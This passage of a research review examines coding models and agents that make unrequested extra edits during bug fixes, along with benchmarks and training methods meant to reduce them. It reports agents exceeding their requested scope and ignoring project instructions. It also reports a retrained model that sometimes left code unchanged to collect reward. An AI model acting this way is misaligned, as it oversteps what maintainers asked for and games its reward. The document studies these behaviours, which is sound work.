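Faros AI also grades the official fix against the same checklist and treats a low grade as a sign that the checklist is faulty. This can miss faults that arise when the official fix is itself tangled. If the checklist for the search-results task included the new check on `size`, the official fix would get full marks and the checklist would seem sound, but an agent that fixed only the reported bug would lose points.

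## Measuring excess edits and training models to avoid them

Some researchers introduce small bugs into working programs so that they know in advance how small a correct patch can be. They then measure how much a model changes beyond what is needed to undo the bug. Two groups have also used such programs to train models to make smaller edits.

### Counting lines that no test runs

An earlier measure, ExcessCode, needs no injected bugs. It comes from *Can It Edit?*, a benchmark of 105 hand-written editing problems with tests that run every line of the reference solution. ExcessCode is the share of a model's changed lines that the tests never run, averaged over the answers that pass. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder scored 1.01 before fine-tuning. The scores are presumably percentages, since some are above 1. *Granite Code Models* (2024)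 used the same measure for IBM's code models, three of which scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

ExcessCode misses most drive-by changes. The search-results patch adds seven lines to `pages.py`. Tests that call both functions with ordinary page sizes would run every added line except the one that raises the error, so ExcessCode would be 1/7, or 14%. The new variable name and spacing would count as necessary because the tests run the lines they appear on.

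Fine-tuning DeepSeekCoder on human commits lowered its score from 1.01 to 0.36, but the standard errors (0.42 and 0.17) are large enough that the drop could be due to chance. Filtering the commits first made almost no difference (0.42 with filtering, 0.41 without). The measure can't detect renames, so these scores don't show whether a model has learned to add them.

### A benchmark with known repairs

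In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started with 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, which supplies a reference solution and tests for each. They automatically injected one or two faults into every solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one, or removing a check for empty input. They kept an altered solution only if it failed the tests.

Undoing the injected faults is then a known correct repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. The functions are also short, averaging about ten lines.

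The main measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Here the sequences are the tokens of two versions of a function:

d(X, Y) = Levenshtein distance between X and Y / number of tokens in the longer one

If C is the broken code, G the known repair and M the model's repair, then

excess edit = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

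The second measure is added complexity:

added complexity = complexity(M) − complexity(G).

Complexity here means cognitive complexity, a score that rises with each branch or loop, and by more when they are nested. Zhu and colleagues calculate both measures only for repairs that pass the tests.

The search-results bug is the same kind of fault. This is the body of the broken function, which has 32 tokens if each name, number, operator and bracket counts as one:

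```
start = (page - 1) * size
stop = start + size - 1
rows = items[start:stop]
tmp = render(rows)
return tmp
```

The known repair deletes two tokens, the minus sign and the 1 at the end of the second line. The table compares it with two larger repairs.

| Repair | Token edits | Distance from broken code | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes `- 1` | 2 | 2/32 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
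| Also renames `tmp` to `html` | 4 | 4/32 = 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Also adds the check on `size` | 14 | 14/40 = 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |

The denominator in the last row is 40 because the check adds ten tokens. New spacing would not count, since the researchers remove comments and formatting before comparing the code.

To test the measures, three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models wrote them. Excluding ties, they judged the repair with the smaller excess edit easier to review in 95% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 97%. The measure of added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. One annotator also read 100 passing repairs with large excess edits and judged the extra edits unnecessary in 79 of them. Another 17 repairs were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

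### How much the models changed

In one problem, a one-line change was enough to fix an off-by-one error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

Each model received two versions of the request, a plain one to fix and complete the function and another that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows selected models with reasoning turned on.

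| Model | Solved, plain | Solved, told to preserve | Excess edit, plain | Excess edit, told to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
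| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 78.2% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 78.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.5 is the researchers' main example of a model that solves most problems but makes large edits. It solved 82.3% of the problems with the plain request, but its average excess was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral Medium solved nearly as many (80.2%) with an excess of only 0.13.

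However, the models that solved the most problems also made the smallest edits. With the plain request, every setting that solved more than 87% of the problems had an excess below 0.12, and every setting that solved less than 75% had an excess above 0.26. This may be partly because a large rewrite gives a model more chances to break something.

The amount of over-editing also varied with the type of fault. The excess was highest, at 0.35, when a slice such as `x[a:b]` had a wrong boundary, even though models solved 87.4% of these problems, the highest rate among the fault types that led to the most over-editing. However, only 3 of the 400 problems have slice faults.

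Neither reasoning nor larger model size reliably reduced the excess. With the plain request, reasoning made most models' edits slightly smaller, but with the preservation request, it made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label what five models did in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, allowing more than one label per repair.

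| Extra change | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewrote how the function computes its result | 63.2% |
| Changed the output or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

Several of these changes alter what the program does, so a tool such as RefactoringMiner would miss many of them. In one repair, the original function wrote one record per line, and GPT-5.5 changed it to write its measurements as a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could break. Five models that relabelled a sample agreed only moderately on which repairs had changed outputs or side effects, so the 34.7% is the least certain of the larger figures.

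### Asking for smaller edits

Asking the models to preserve code reduced the excess edit in all 50 settings, from 0.195 to 0.131 on average. Added complexity fell by 26.6%. The share of problems solved rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings, but it fell by about four points each for DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Magistral Medium.

The preservation request had the largest effect on the models with the largest edits. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, while Claude Opus 4.7 had little room to improve. Even with the request, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it.

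The plain request asked the model to "fix and complete" the function, which may have encouraged some of the additions. A developer who asks only for a fix might get smaller edits. The wording wouldn't explain why the models differ so much, because it was the same for all of them.

More specific instructions reduced excess edits further on Qwen3-14B, the only model the researchers tried them on. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the preservation request. It fell to 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 when they allowed at most three changed lines. The model solved between 79.0% and 81.3% of the problems in all four cases.

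In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a similar instruction, asking it to make minimal changes while repairing code. The instruction lowered the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 69.5% to 56.0% in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, but raised it slightly in Python, from 84.5% to 86.9%.

### Training on small repairs

Developers would not have to repeat such an instruction if training made small edits the default. Zhu and colleagues tested four training methods for this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the training data, they injected one to ten faults into each of 4,141 programs. They then tested the model on the same types of fault and on 20 new types, such as swapping `min` and `max` or replacing `break` with `continue`.

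- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the known repairs.
- A second version of fine-tuning had the model write eight repairs per program and trained it on the three smallest that passed.
- Preference training taught it to prefer the smallest passing repair over the largest.
- Reinforcement learning had it write 16 repairs per program and gave each a reward.

The reward was

0.1 − excess edit

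for a repair that passed the tests and −0.2 for one that didn't. Deleting only `- 1` in the search-results function would earn 0.10. Adding the rename would reduce this to 0.04, and adding the check on `size` as well would reduce it to −0.19, almost as bad as failing. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 would earn less than a failed one.

| Training | Solved, familiar faults | Solved, new faults | Excess edit, new faults | General coding score |
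|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.01 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.11 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.09 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.05 | 33.2% |

The general coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a separate test on which the model scored 32.6% before training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired nearly all the familiar faults but failed on more than half of the new ones, and its general score fell by almost half. It seems to have learned to reverse particular faults. Its average excess on the new faults covers only the repairs that passed, so the tiny figure doesn't show that the model repairs them well.

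The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed about the same share of the new faults as the one trained on preferences, but with roughly half the excess editing. Its general coding score rose from 32.6% to 33.2%, which is too small a change to count as an improvement.

In a second experiment, with one fault per program, the untrained model solved 74.5% of the problems with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it solved 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. So the training made repairs smaller but had little effect on how many problems the model solved.

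The researchers also repeated the reinforcement learning while updating only a small set of added weights. This worked nearly as well as full training, and they conclude that making small edits is a style a model can adopt without learning a new skill.

The preference also carried over to real bugs in another language. On Java bugs from the Defects4J collection that need changes in a single method, the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 after training. But the trained model solved only 7.0% of these bugs (7.4% before training), so the comparison is based on a small number of easy bugs.

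### PRepair

Ke and colleagues' method, PRepair, has the model create its own training bugs. For each task, the model gets a correct program and inserts subtle bugs to produce 32 versions. The method keeps four of these, chosen so that even the two most alike differ as much as possible, to avoid training on the same mistake four times. It then discards any version that still passes the tests. This produced 10,242 broken programs from 2,869 LeetCode tasks in Python.

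The model then writes eight repairs for each broken program. PRepair measures the edit cost of a repair as

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced / lines in the broken program.

An incorrect repair always gets a reward of 0. If too few of the eight repairs are correct, each correct one gets 1, and its size doesn't matter. Once the share of correct repairs reaches a threshold, a correct repair gets

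1 − β × σ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its edit cost exceeds the average among the correct repairs. The function σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the main Python experiment with the larger of two models, the threshold was 80% and β was 0.05, so a correct repair always earned at least 0.95.

A penalty this small can still have a strong effect, because training subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight repairs are correct, and four make the same small edit while four make the same large one. The small edits earn a reward of about 0.987 and the large ones about 0.963. These become scores of +1 and −1, the same as if half of the repairs had been correct and half incorrect. If one of the eight fails, its reward of 0 increases the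 standard deviation so much that the size of the edits hardly affects the scores.

Ke and colleagues measure success with fix1@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests with an edit cost no higher than the reference repair's. In the search-results function, deleting `- 1` changes one line and would count. A repair that also renamed `tmp` would be correct but would not count, because it would change three lines. They also report looser versions that allow 1.5 or 2 times the reference's edit cost, which would still exclude the three-line repair.

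The results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, were as follows.

| Condition | Python solved | Python fix1@1 | Verilog solved | Verilog fix1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

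In their abstract, Ke and colleagues report a gain of "up to 31.4%", which refers to the 31.4-point rise from 36.7% to 68.1% on Verilog. Their conclusion cites a slightly larger gain of 34.2 points, by the smaller model on Python.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on correctness alone made the model better at repair but much worse at keeping its edits small. The training data contained only tasks with tests, with no human commits. On new faults, the model trained on correctness alone had an excess of 0.189, nearly four times the 0.050 of the model trained with their full, edit-aware reward. In one example, a rounding function had `floor` and `ceil` swapped on two lines. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the one trained with the edit-aware reward just swapped the two calls back.

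### When a small edit is the wrong goal

A smaller repair can be worse than a larger one. A model could fix the search-results function by replacing the 1 with a 0, which gives `stop = start + size - 0`. That changes one token, while the known repair deletes two, so the excess is 1/32 − 2/32 = −0.03. Zhu and colleagues' reward would be 0.13 for this fix and only 0.10 for the known repair. PRepair's reward would be the same for both because each changes one line. After supervised fine-tuning, 21.3% of the Qwen model's correct repairs of new faults changed fewer tokens than the known repair, and so had negative excess.

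Injected faults also make the goal easier than it is for many real bugs, because a working program has been broken in only one or two places and a small repair must exist. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward based only on edit size, with no check for correctness, solved 77.5% of the problems. They attribute this mainly to how they built the data, in which the correct solution is also a minimal edit.

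Some real fixes require restructuring, such as adding a parameter to a method and updating every caller. Others need a change in a second file, like the home page change in the search-results example. The BigCodeBench problems and PRepair's Python tests consist of single functions, so they don't test whether a model would make such changes, and training on them may not teach it to look for them.

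The two rewards would treat a necessary restructuring differently. Zhu and colleagues subtract the size of the known repair, so a model could restructure as much as the reference patch does without a penalty. For real bugs, the reference would usually be a human patch, and if that patch included cleanup, the model could make unrelated edits up to the size of that cleanup without a penalty. Their reward compares only patch sizes, unlike SWE-RL's similarity reward, so the model wouldn't have to predict which cleanup the human had done.

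PRepair needs no reference patch during training. It compares correct repairs with one another, so restructuring carries no special penalty if every correct repair includes it. But if one attempt passes with a quick workaround, which is more likely when the tests are weak, the workaround earns a higher reward than a thorough fix.

Both studies contain signs that too much pressure for small edits can make a model solve fewer problems. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25, the share of Python problems solved fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with one fault per program, preference training reduced the excess to 0.013, but the model solved 64.0% of the problems, about ten percentage points less than before training.

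Ke and colleagues also question their measure of size. Changing one line out of three has the same edit cost as changing ten out of thirty, although ten lines take longer to review.

Neither study tested an agent that works in a full repository. Such an agent has to find the fault before fixing it and may also add tests or documentation. RefUntangle edits finished patches, so it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

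### Instructions in agent files

Many projects give agents standing instructions in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent framework loads at the start of each session. A maintainer could use this file to ask for small patches or separate commits. The programmer Kent Beck reports in *Free Idea* that system prompts sometimes get agents to separate changes in behaviour from changes in structure, but that the agents readily abandon this when they run into trouble.

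Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow these files. They collected 621 versions of the files and 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made while those versions were in effect. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script for each instruction to check whether a commit complied. Only 2,053 instructions had an accepted script and at least one commit it applied to.

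The average instruction had a compliance rate of 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average.

| Compliance with the instruction | Share of instructions |
|---|---|
| In every commit checked | 54.4% |
| In some commits | 8.3% |
| In none | 37.3% |

Small samples explain part of this split. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and the 26.3% with exactly one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

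Rules about commits belong mostly to the "development process" category, which includes commit formats and branching. Average compliance with the category's 50 instructions was 34.0%, the lowest of any category with at least that many, and the median was zero. The difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant when the researchers required at least three commits per instruction, which left only 14 of the 50. They tentatively suggest that projects enforce such rules with automatic checks. A check can reject a badly formatted commit message, but deciding whether a commit mixes two purposes is much harder.

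The study reports no result for instructions about scope, such as a request to leave unrelated code alone. Its scripts would be poorly suited to checking such instructions, because they receive the full contents of each file before and after a commit but no list of the changed lines. The scripts can even favour drive-by changes. Suppose a file requires a certain naming style, and an agent fixes a bug in a module that already contains ten badly named variables. The script may count the rule as broken if the agent leaves those names alone, but will count it as followed if the agent renames all ten.

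The scripts are also unreliable. One researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly checked their instruction. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which makes compliance look too low. But 62.3% of all accepted scripts report compliance when a commit gives them nothing to check, so compliance can look too high if an irrelevant commit gets through the filter.

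Even a correct script can't show whether the agent complied because of the instruction, since the agent might have done the same without it. Voria and colleagues cite a controlled study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used a tool far more often when the file named it, so the files affect behaviour in at least some cases. A similar test for scope would compare an agent's patches on the same tasks with and without an instruction in the file to keep changes minimal.

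## Whether agents learned tangling from human histories

Language models learn to program largely from open-source repositories, where people often mix refactoring into other commits. Tian and colleagues suggest that coding agents "may inherit" this practice, which would explain their unrequested refactoring. Later in the paper they say more firmly that agents tend to reproduce refactoring patterns from their training data but often can't judge whether a refactoring is necessary or safe. They encourage companies that train models to try untangling bug-fix commits before training on them.

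They infer this from resemblance and did not test it. Agents' failed refactorings look to them like common mistakes in human commits, and agents' most frequent refactoring is also common in human code. But existing data can partly test the claim. If agents learned to tangle from people, they should refactor about as often as people do and in similar ways, and a model trained on cleaner commits should tangle less.

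Code models such as Seed-Coder train on millions of human commits, so they have had the opportunity to learn tangling, but this exposure alone doesn't show that they learned it.

### Rates of refactoring

Agents refactored in 21% of patches, compared with 37% for humans on the same issues. A model that simply copied human behaviour would refactor as often as humans do.

However, the human rate depends heavily on which commits a researcher counts. Tian and colleagues cite a study that found tangled refactoring in about 15.8% of commits in datasets for predicting which commits introduce bugs. Agents exceed that rate. Models are trained on millions of ordinary commits, so 15.8% may be closer to the rate in their training data than the rate in 128 benchmark patches is. But many ordinary commits are smaller than the fixes for the benchmark's issues and leave less room for refactoring. The rates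 therefore rule out only the simplest version of the claim, in which agents tangle as often as humans do on the same tasks.

### Kinds of refactoring

Extract Variable was the agents' most common refactoring. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that models learned it from training data, because it ranks second in a collection of 536 commits from 185 open-source projects. But the humans who resolved the benchmark's issues used Extract Method more often, so the agents resemble only one of the two human samples.

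Horikawa and colleagues make a broader comparison using GitHub data and sort refactorings into three levels. High-level ones change only the signature of a method, class or field, which is the part other code relies on, such as its name. Low-level ones change only the code inside a method, and medium-level ones change both. The last column below gives each level's share of the 103 kinds of refactoring that RefactoringMiner can detect.

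| Level | Agents' refactorings | Humans' refactorings | Kinds the tool can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 52.4% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| Medium | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Low | 27.6% | 24.4% | 23.3% |

The percentages for agents and humans are very similar here, but this may be only weak evidence that agents inherited their habits from humans. Both are also close to the percentages in the last column, which anyone would get by using all 103 kinds on the tool's list equally often.

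The comparison also takes its human figures from a separate study of refactoring in test and production code. The agents' figures cover only commits that appeared to be labeled as refactoring, so they leave out much of the tangled refactoring that the claim is about. The earlier version of the paper showed a much wider gap between agents and humans in low-level refactoring.

The differences are larger for individual kinds of refactoring. Renaming a variable made up 7.6% of agents' refactorings and 3.3% of humans', while changing a variable's type was slightly more common among humans (7.7% versus 6.8%). Moving a class was one of the agents' two most common high-level refactorings, at 5.3%, but five commits contained about a third of those moves. Adding an annotation to a method was the most common high-level refactoring among humans and wasn't in the agents' top three. Yet Tian and colleagues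 cite a study of 86 Java projects by Ottenhof and colleagues, which found that annotation changes dominated agents' refactoring.

Agents and humans differ more in their stated reasons for refactoring than in the refactorings themselves. Horikawa and colleagues report that maintainability motivated 52.5% of agents' refactoring commits and 11.7% of human refactoring. Removing duplicate code motivated 1.1% of agents' commits and 13.7% of human refactoring. However, a language model assigned the agents' reasons, and the human figures come from an older study at Microsoft. "Maintainability" also served as a catch-all and was involved in 8 of the 12 disagreements between the two people who checked the labels. Developers may also give agents more routine cleanup, in which case the difference reflects the requests rather than what the models learned.

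### Models and frameworks that differ

Doubao 1.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Thinking come from the same company, but Pro refactored in 11.46% of its patches, using 12 kinds of refactoring, and Thinking in 24.92%, using 49 kinds. Tian and colleagues mention speculation that such models share much of their training data. If these two do, human commits can't explain why Thinking refactors about twice as often. The cause would have to be something that differs between them, such as the later stages of training.

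The framework also affects how often models refactor. The same twelve models refactored much more often with SWE-agent than with OpenHands.

A weaker version of the claim is consistent with all of this. Models may learn from human commits what drive-by refactoring looks like and when people do it, while later training, instructions and tools determine how often the models do it. This is plausible, but it is compatible with almost any rate of refactoring, so researchers would have to change the training data to test it, rather than just count refactorings.

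Zi and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models separately on AgentPack and on human commits. But they checked only whether the resulting models' code passed the tests, not whether it included unrelated changes.

### How much comes from the task

Agents could also refactor on the same kinds of issue as humans because those issues need it. They refactored in 30% of patches where the human had refactored and in 17% where the human hadn't. If they had refactored in 17% of patches in both groups, about 174 of their 791 patches with refactoring (22%) would have had none.

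This gap may mean that agents learned from human commits to recognize code that people tend to tidy, but the task itself can produce the same pattern. If a new feature requires an extra parameter, the human and the agent will both add one, whether or not the agent has learned from tangled commits.

RefUntangle's two models classified 54% and 42% of agents' refactorings as necessary for the fix. If these classifications are roughly right, about half of the refactorings that count as tangled can be explained without reference to training data.

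The 393 patches in which only the agent refactored are more likely to reflect a learned habit, though some of those refactorings may also have been necessary.

The 13-point difference is also less certain than it would be if the 3,691 patches were independent, because up to 36 of them address the same issue. If an issue practically requires a new parameter, 30 agents may add it, and all 30 patches will then contain refactoring for the same reason.

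A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If all the patches were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. To allow for similar patches, statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patches per issue and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The benchmark has about 29 usable patches per issue. If ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 28 × 0.2 = 6.6, and the margin would grow to about 7 points. If all agents behaved identically on each issue, only the 128 issues would count, and the margin would be about 15 points, more than the difference itself. The true value of ρ is unknown. The difference is probably real, but its size is hard to pin down.

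### Rewards that count only tests

Training could also produce extra edits without any human example. Suppose that during reinforcement learning an agent sometimes adds a check like the one on `size`. In 5% of tasks, the check turns a failing patch into a passing one because a hidden test happens to require it. In 1% it does the reverse, and in the other 94% the agent isn't penalized for it. The check then raises the success rate by four percentage points, so training will make such checks more common.

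Rewards for correct output are common in training code models. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier methods that use them. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, such a reward made a model worse at keeping its edits small, even though the practice tasks contained no human commits. However, the model had already been pretrained, so the reward may have strengthened a tendency it learned from human code.

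A test-only reward would explain added checks better than renames. Changing `tmp` to `html` can't make a test pass, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage it. Most of the oversized repairs that Zhu, Lim and Kan studied contained added checks or fallbacks, which fits this explanation. But Extract Variable, the agents' most common refactoring, doesn't help a patch pass tests.

### Preference training

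In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred one. Someone comparing two finished functions may well choose the one with input checks, descriptive names and a tidier structure. They benefit from each addition without having to review it as part of a patch. A model trained on many such choices could make both kinds of extra edit, adding the check on `size` and renaming `tmp`. Preference training could also explain why models with similar pretraining behave differently.

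This is a hypothesis, and the effect could be the opposite. The programmers in Zhu, Lim and Kan's study nearly always found the smaller of two repairs easier to review, so preference training based on which patch is easier to review would favour small patches. The result depends on whether the people comparing answers look at the finished code or the changed lines, and on what they have been told to value.

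### Rewriting code to change one line

Some tools ask the model to write out a whole function even if only one line needs to change. The model then has to copy everything else correctly. Suppose it needlessly changes one token in a thousand. In a 300-token function, the chance of at least one such change is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

If the model writes only a ten-token replacement for the faulty line, the chance of a slip is about 1%. Real models don't make independent slips at a constant rate, but the example shows how rewriting more code gives a model more opportunities to change something, even if no one taught it to tidy.

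Zi and colleagues found that the format of an edit affects how well a model repairs bugs. They trained copies of a 6.7-billion-parameter model on the same sample of edits in two formats. One copy learned to write out the new version of the code it was shown, and it repaired 52% of the bugs. The other learned to write search-and-replace instructions, and it repaired 36%. They didn't measure the size of the edits, so the test doesn't show whether rewriting causes over-editing. But the higher repair rate gives developers a reason to choose a format that makes a model rewrite more code.

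Differences in editing tools could explain some of the gap between agent frameworks, but they can't explain all over-editing. Zhong and colleagues found that even when models write out the same functions in full, the sizes of their edits vary widely.

### A model's own style

A model may also change code because it would have written the code differently. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making a requested change to a function that Qwen3.5 had written. The researchers tested whether models generally edit other models' code more than their own.

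The researchers took functions from merged Rust pull requests and had five models write their own versions of each function as it was before the pull request. A model got the function's signature, a description and some surrounding code, but not the original function. If its version failed the tests, the model could try to repair it, usually for up to six rounds. During repairs, one copy of the model saw the developer's code but could describe the problem only in words, and another copy wrote the correction. The researchers discarded any version more than 50% similar to the developer's, to exclude code the model had memorized or copied.

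Each of the five models then made the pull request's change to every remaining version, including its own. The researchers measured how many characters each edit inserted, deleted or replaced, after standardizing the formatting and removing comments. Because some changes are much larger than others, they rescaled the results for each task:

(edit − smallest edit) / (largest edit − smallest edit).

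If the five edits changed 40, 50, 60, 80 and 140 characters, the 60-character edit would score (60 − 40) / (140 − 40) = 0.2. The table gives the averages, with each model's edits to its own code in bold.

| Code written by | Qwen3.5 35B | GPT-OSS 20B | Olmo3 7B | Olmo3.1 32B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | **0.24** | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.27 | **0.30** | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
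| Olmo3 7B | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 | **0.25** | 0.33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.32 | **0.32** |

The four models other than Haiku 4.5 edited their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons. Seven of those 14 differences were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Olmo3 7B, which had no significant result in either direction. Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, edited its own code more than that of three of the other four models.

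The comparison is weakened because each row covers different functions. A model's own code includes only the functions it wrote correctly, from 68 for Olmo3 7B to 549 for Qwen3.5. Rescaling adjusts for the size of a change but not for how well a task suits a particular editor. The distances also include failed edits, which can be small because they are incomplete.

These results make it likely that style affects the size of edits, at least for some models. They don't rule out inheritance from humans, because human code is an obvious source of a model's style, and people also rename variables to suit their taste. The researchers didn't have the models edit the developers' original functions, so the study doesn't show whether models change human code more than they change each other's.

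Style and rewriting may also have a combined effect, since all five models had to write out the full function. A model copying its own code mostly repeats names it would have chosen anyway, but when it copies someone else's code, it may replace a name with one it would normally use.

### What successful retraining leaves open

Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits, to make smaller ones. They used 355 tasks in which the code came from Qwen3.5. The reward multiplied two scores. The first depended on whether the code compiled and passed its tests:

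0.2 × compiles + 0.4 × share of old tests passed + 0.4 × share of new tests passed.

The second penalized size:

1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer),

where D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1).

| Code written by | Edit size before | Edit size after | Passed all tests before | Passed all tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 18.4% |
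| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 20.9% |

These sizes aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table because the scale, though similar, uses a larger group of editors. Edits also got smaller on tasks that the model solved both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come only from failed attempts. A detailed instruction to leave names, control flow and error handling alone had no consistent effect, whereas a simpler request did in Zhu, Lim and Kan's tests of other models.

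Some of the reduction came from the trained model returning the function unchanged, which it did in about 20% of cases. The reward helps explain this. An unchanged function that still compiles and passes its old tests gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, with almost no penalty for size. A fully correct edit as large as the developer's gets 1 / 1.33 = 0.75. If the correct edit has about 1.4 times as many characters and lines as the developer's, D doubles and the reward falls to 1 / 1.66 = 0.60, no better than leaving the code alone. The model also sometimes failed to make a rename that the task required.

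The training worked, but it doesn't show why Olmo3 7B originally made large edits. The reward penalizes large edits whatever their cause, so the training should succeed whether they came from human commits, a test-only reward or the model's own stylistic preferences. The retraining by Ke and colleagues and by Zhu, Lim and Kan leaves the original cause open for the same reason.

The same caution applies to claims that training makes edits larger. To show that a commercial agent over-edits because it was rewarded only for correctness, researchers would need versions of its model from before and after that training.

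### An experiment that could test inheritance

The most direct test would be to train three copies of one base model on tangled and untangled versions of the same commits. Lin and colleagues' method of combining consecutive commits by one developer could supply both versions without labelling. For example, if a developer commits a fix with the message "Fix missing last result on each page" and then a rename with the message "Rename tmp to html", the two separate commits are the untangled version and the combined commit is the tangled one.

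| Copy | Training examples | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Untangled | The fix and the rename, separately | Each change has its own |
| Tangled | Both changes in one patch | Mentions only the fix |
| Tangled but described | Both changes in one patch | Mentions both |

All three copies would see the same changed lines. If the inheritance claim is right, the second copy should add more unrequested changes than the first. The third would show whether the cause is the mixture or the missing mention of the rename, since a model that learns to make two changes when the message asks for two isn't learning to over-edit. The researchers would also need to train each copy by the same amount and repeat the training several times, because results vary by chance between runs.

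The base model should have been trained on as few commits as possible. If it had already been trained on millions of tangled ones, a short period of training on cleaner commits might not undo their effect, and finding no difference would be hard to interpret. A model trained only on snapshots of source files would be a better starting point, and a university group could afford to fine-tune it. Zi and colleagues used 118,848 examples for their Python models, far more than Lin and colleagues' 800 series, but a program could collect more series automatically.

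All the copies should then attempt the same issues in one agent framework, with identical tools and instructions. Besides running the tests, the researchers would have to count refactorings and excess edits, and have programmers who don't know which copy wrote a patch judge whether each extra change was necessary.

The experiment would need many issues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refactoring rate from 21% to 16% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 940 independent patches per copy. Eight attempts at each of the benchmark's 128 Java issues would produce 1,024 patches, but attempts at the same issue wouldn't be independent. Using the same issues for every copy would recover some of the lost precision.

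A difference between the copies trained on tangled commits and those trained on untangled ones would show that tangled commits can cause over-editing. They might not cause it in finished agents, though, because later training could erase or overwhelm the effect. Researchers could check this by giving some copies of each kind the same reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on passing tests. If the gap persisted, learning from tangled commits would be a good explanation for over-editing even in models with that kind of later training. If all the copies ended up making equally large edits, the reward would be the more likely cause.
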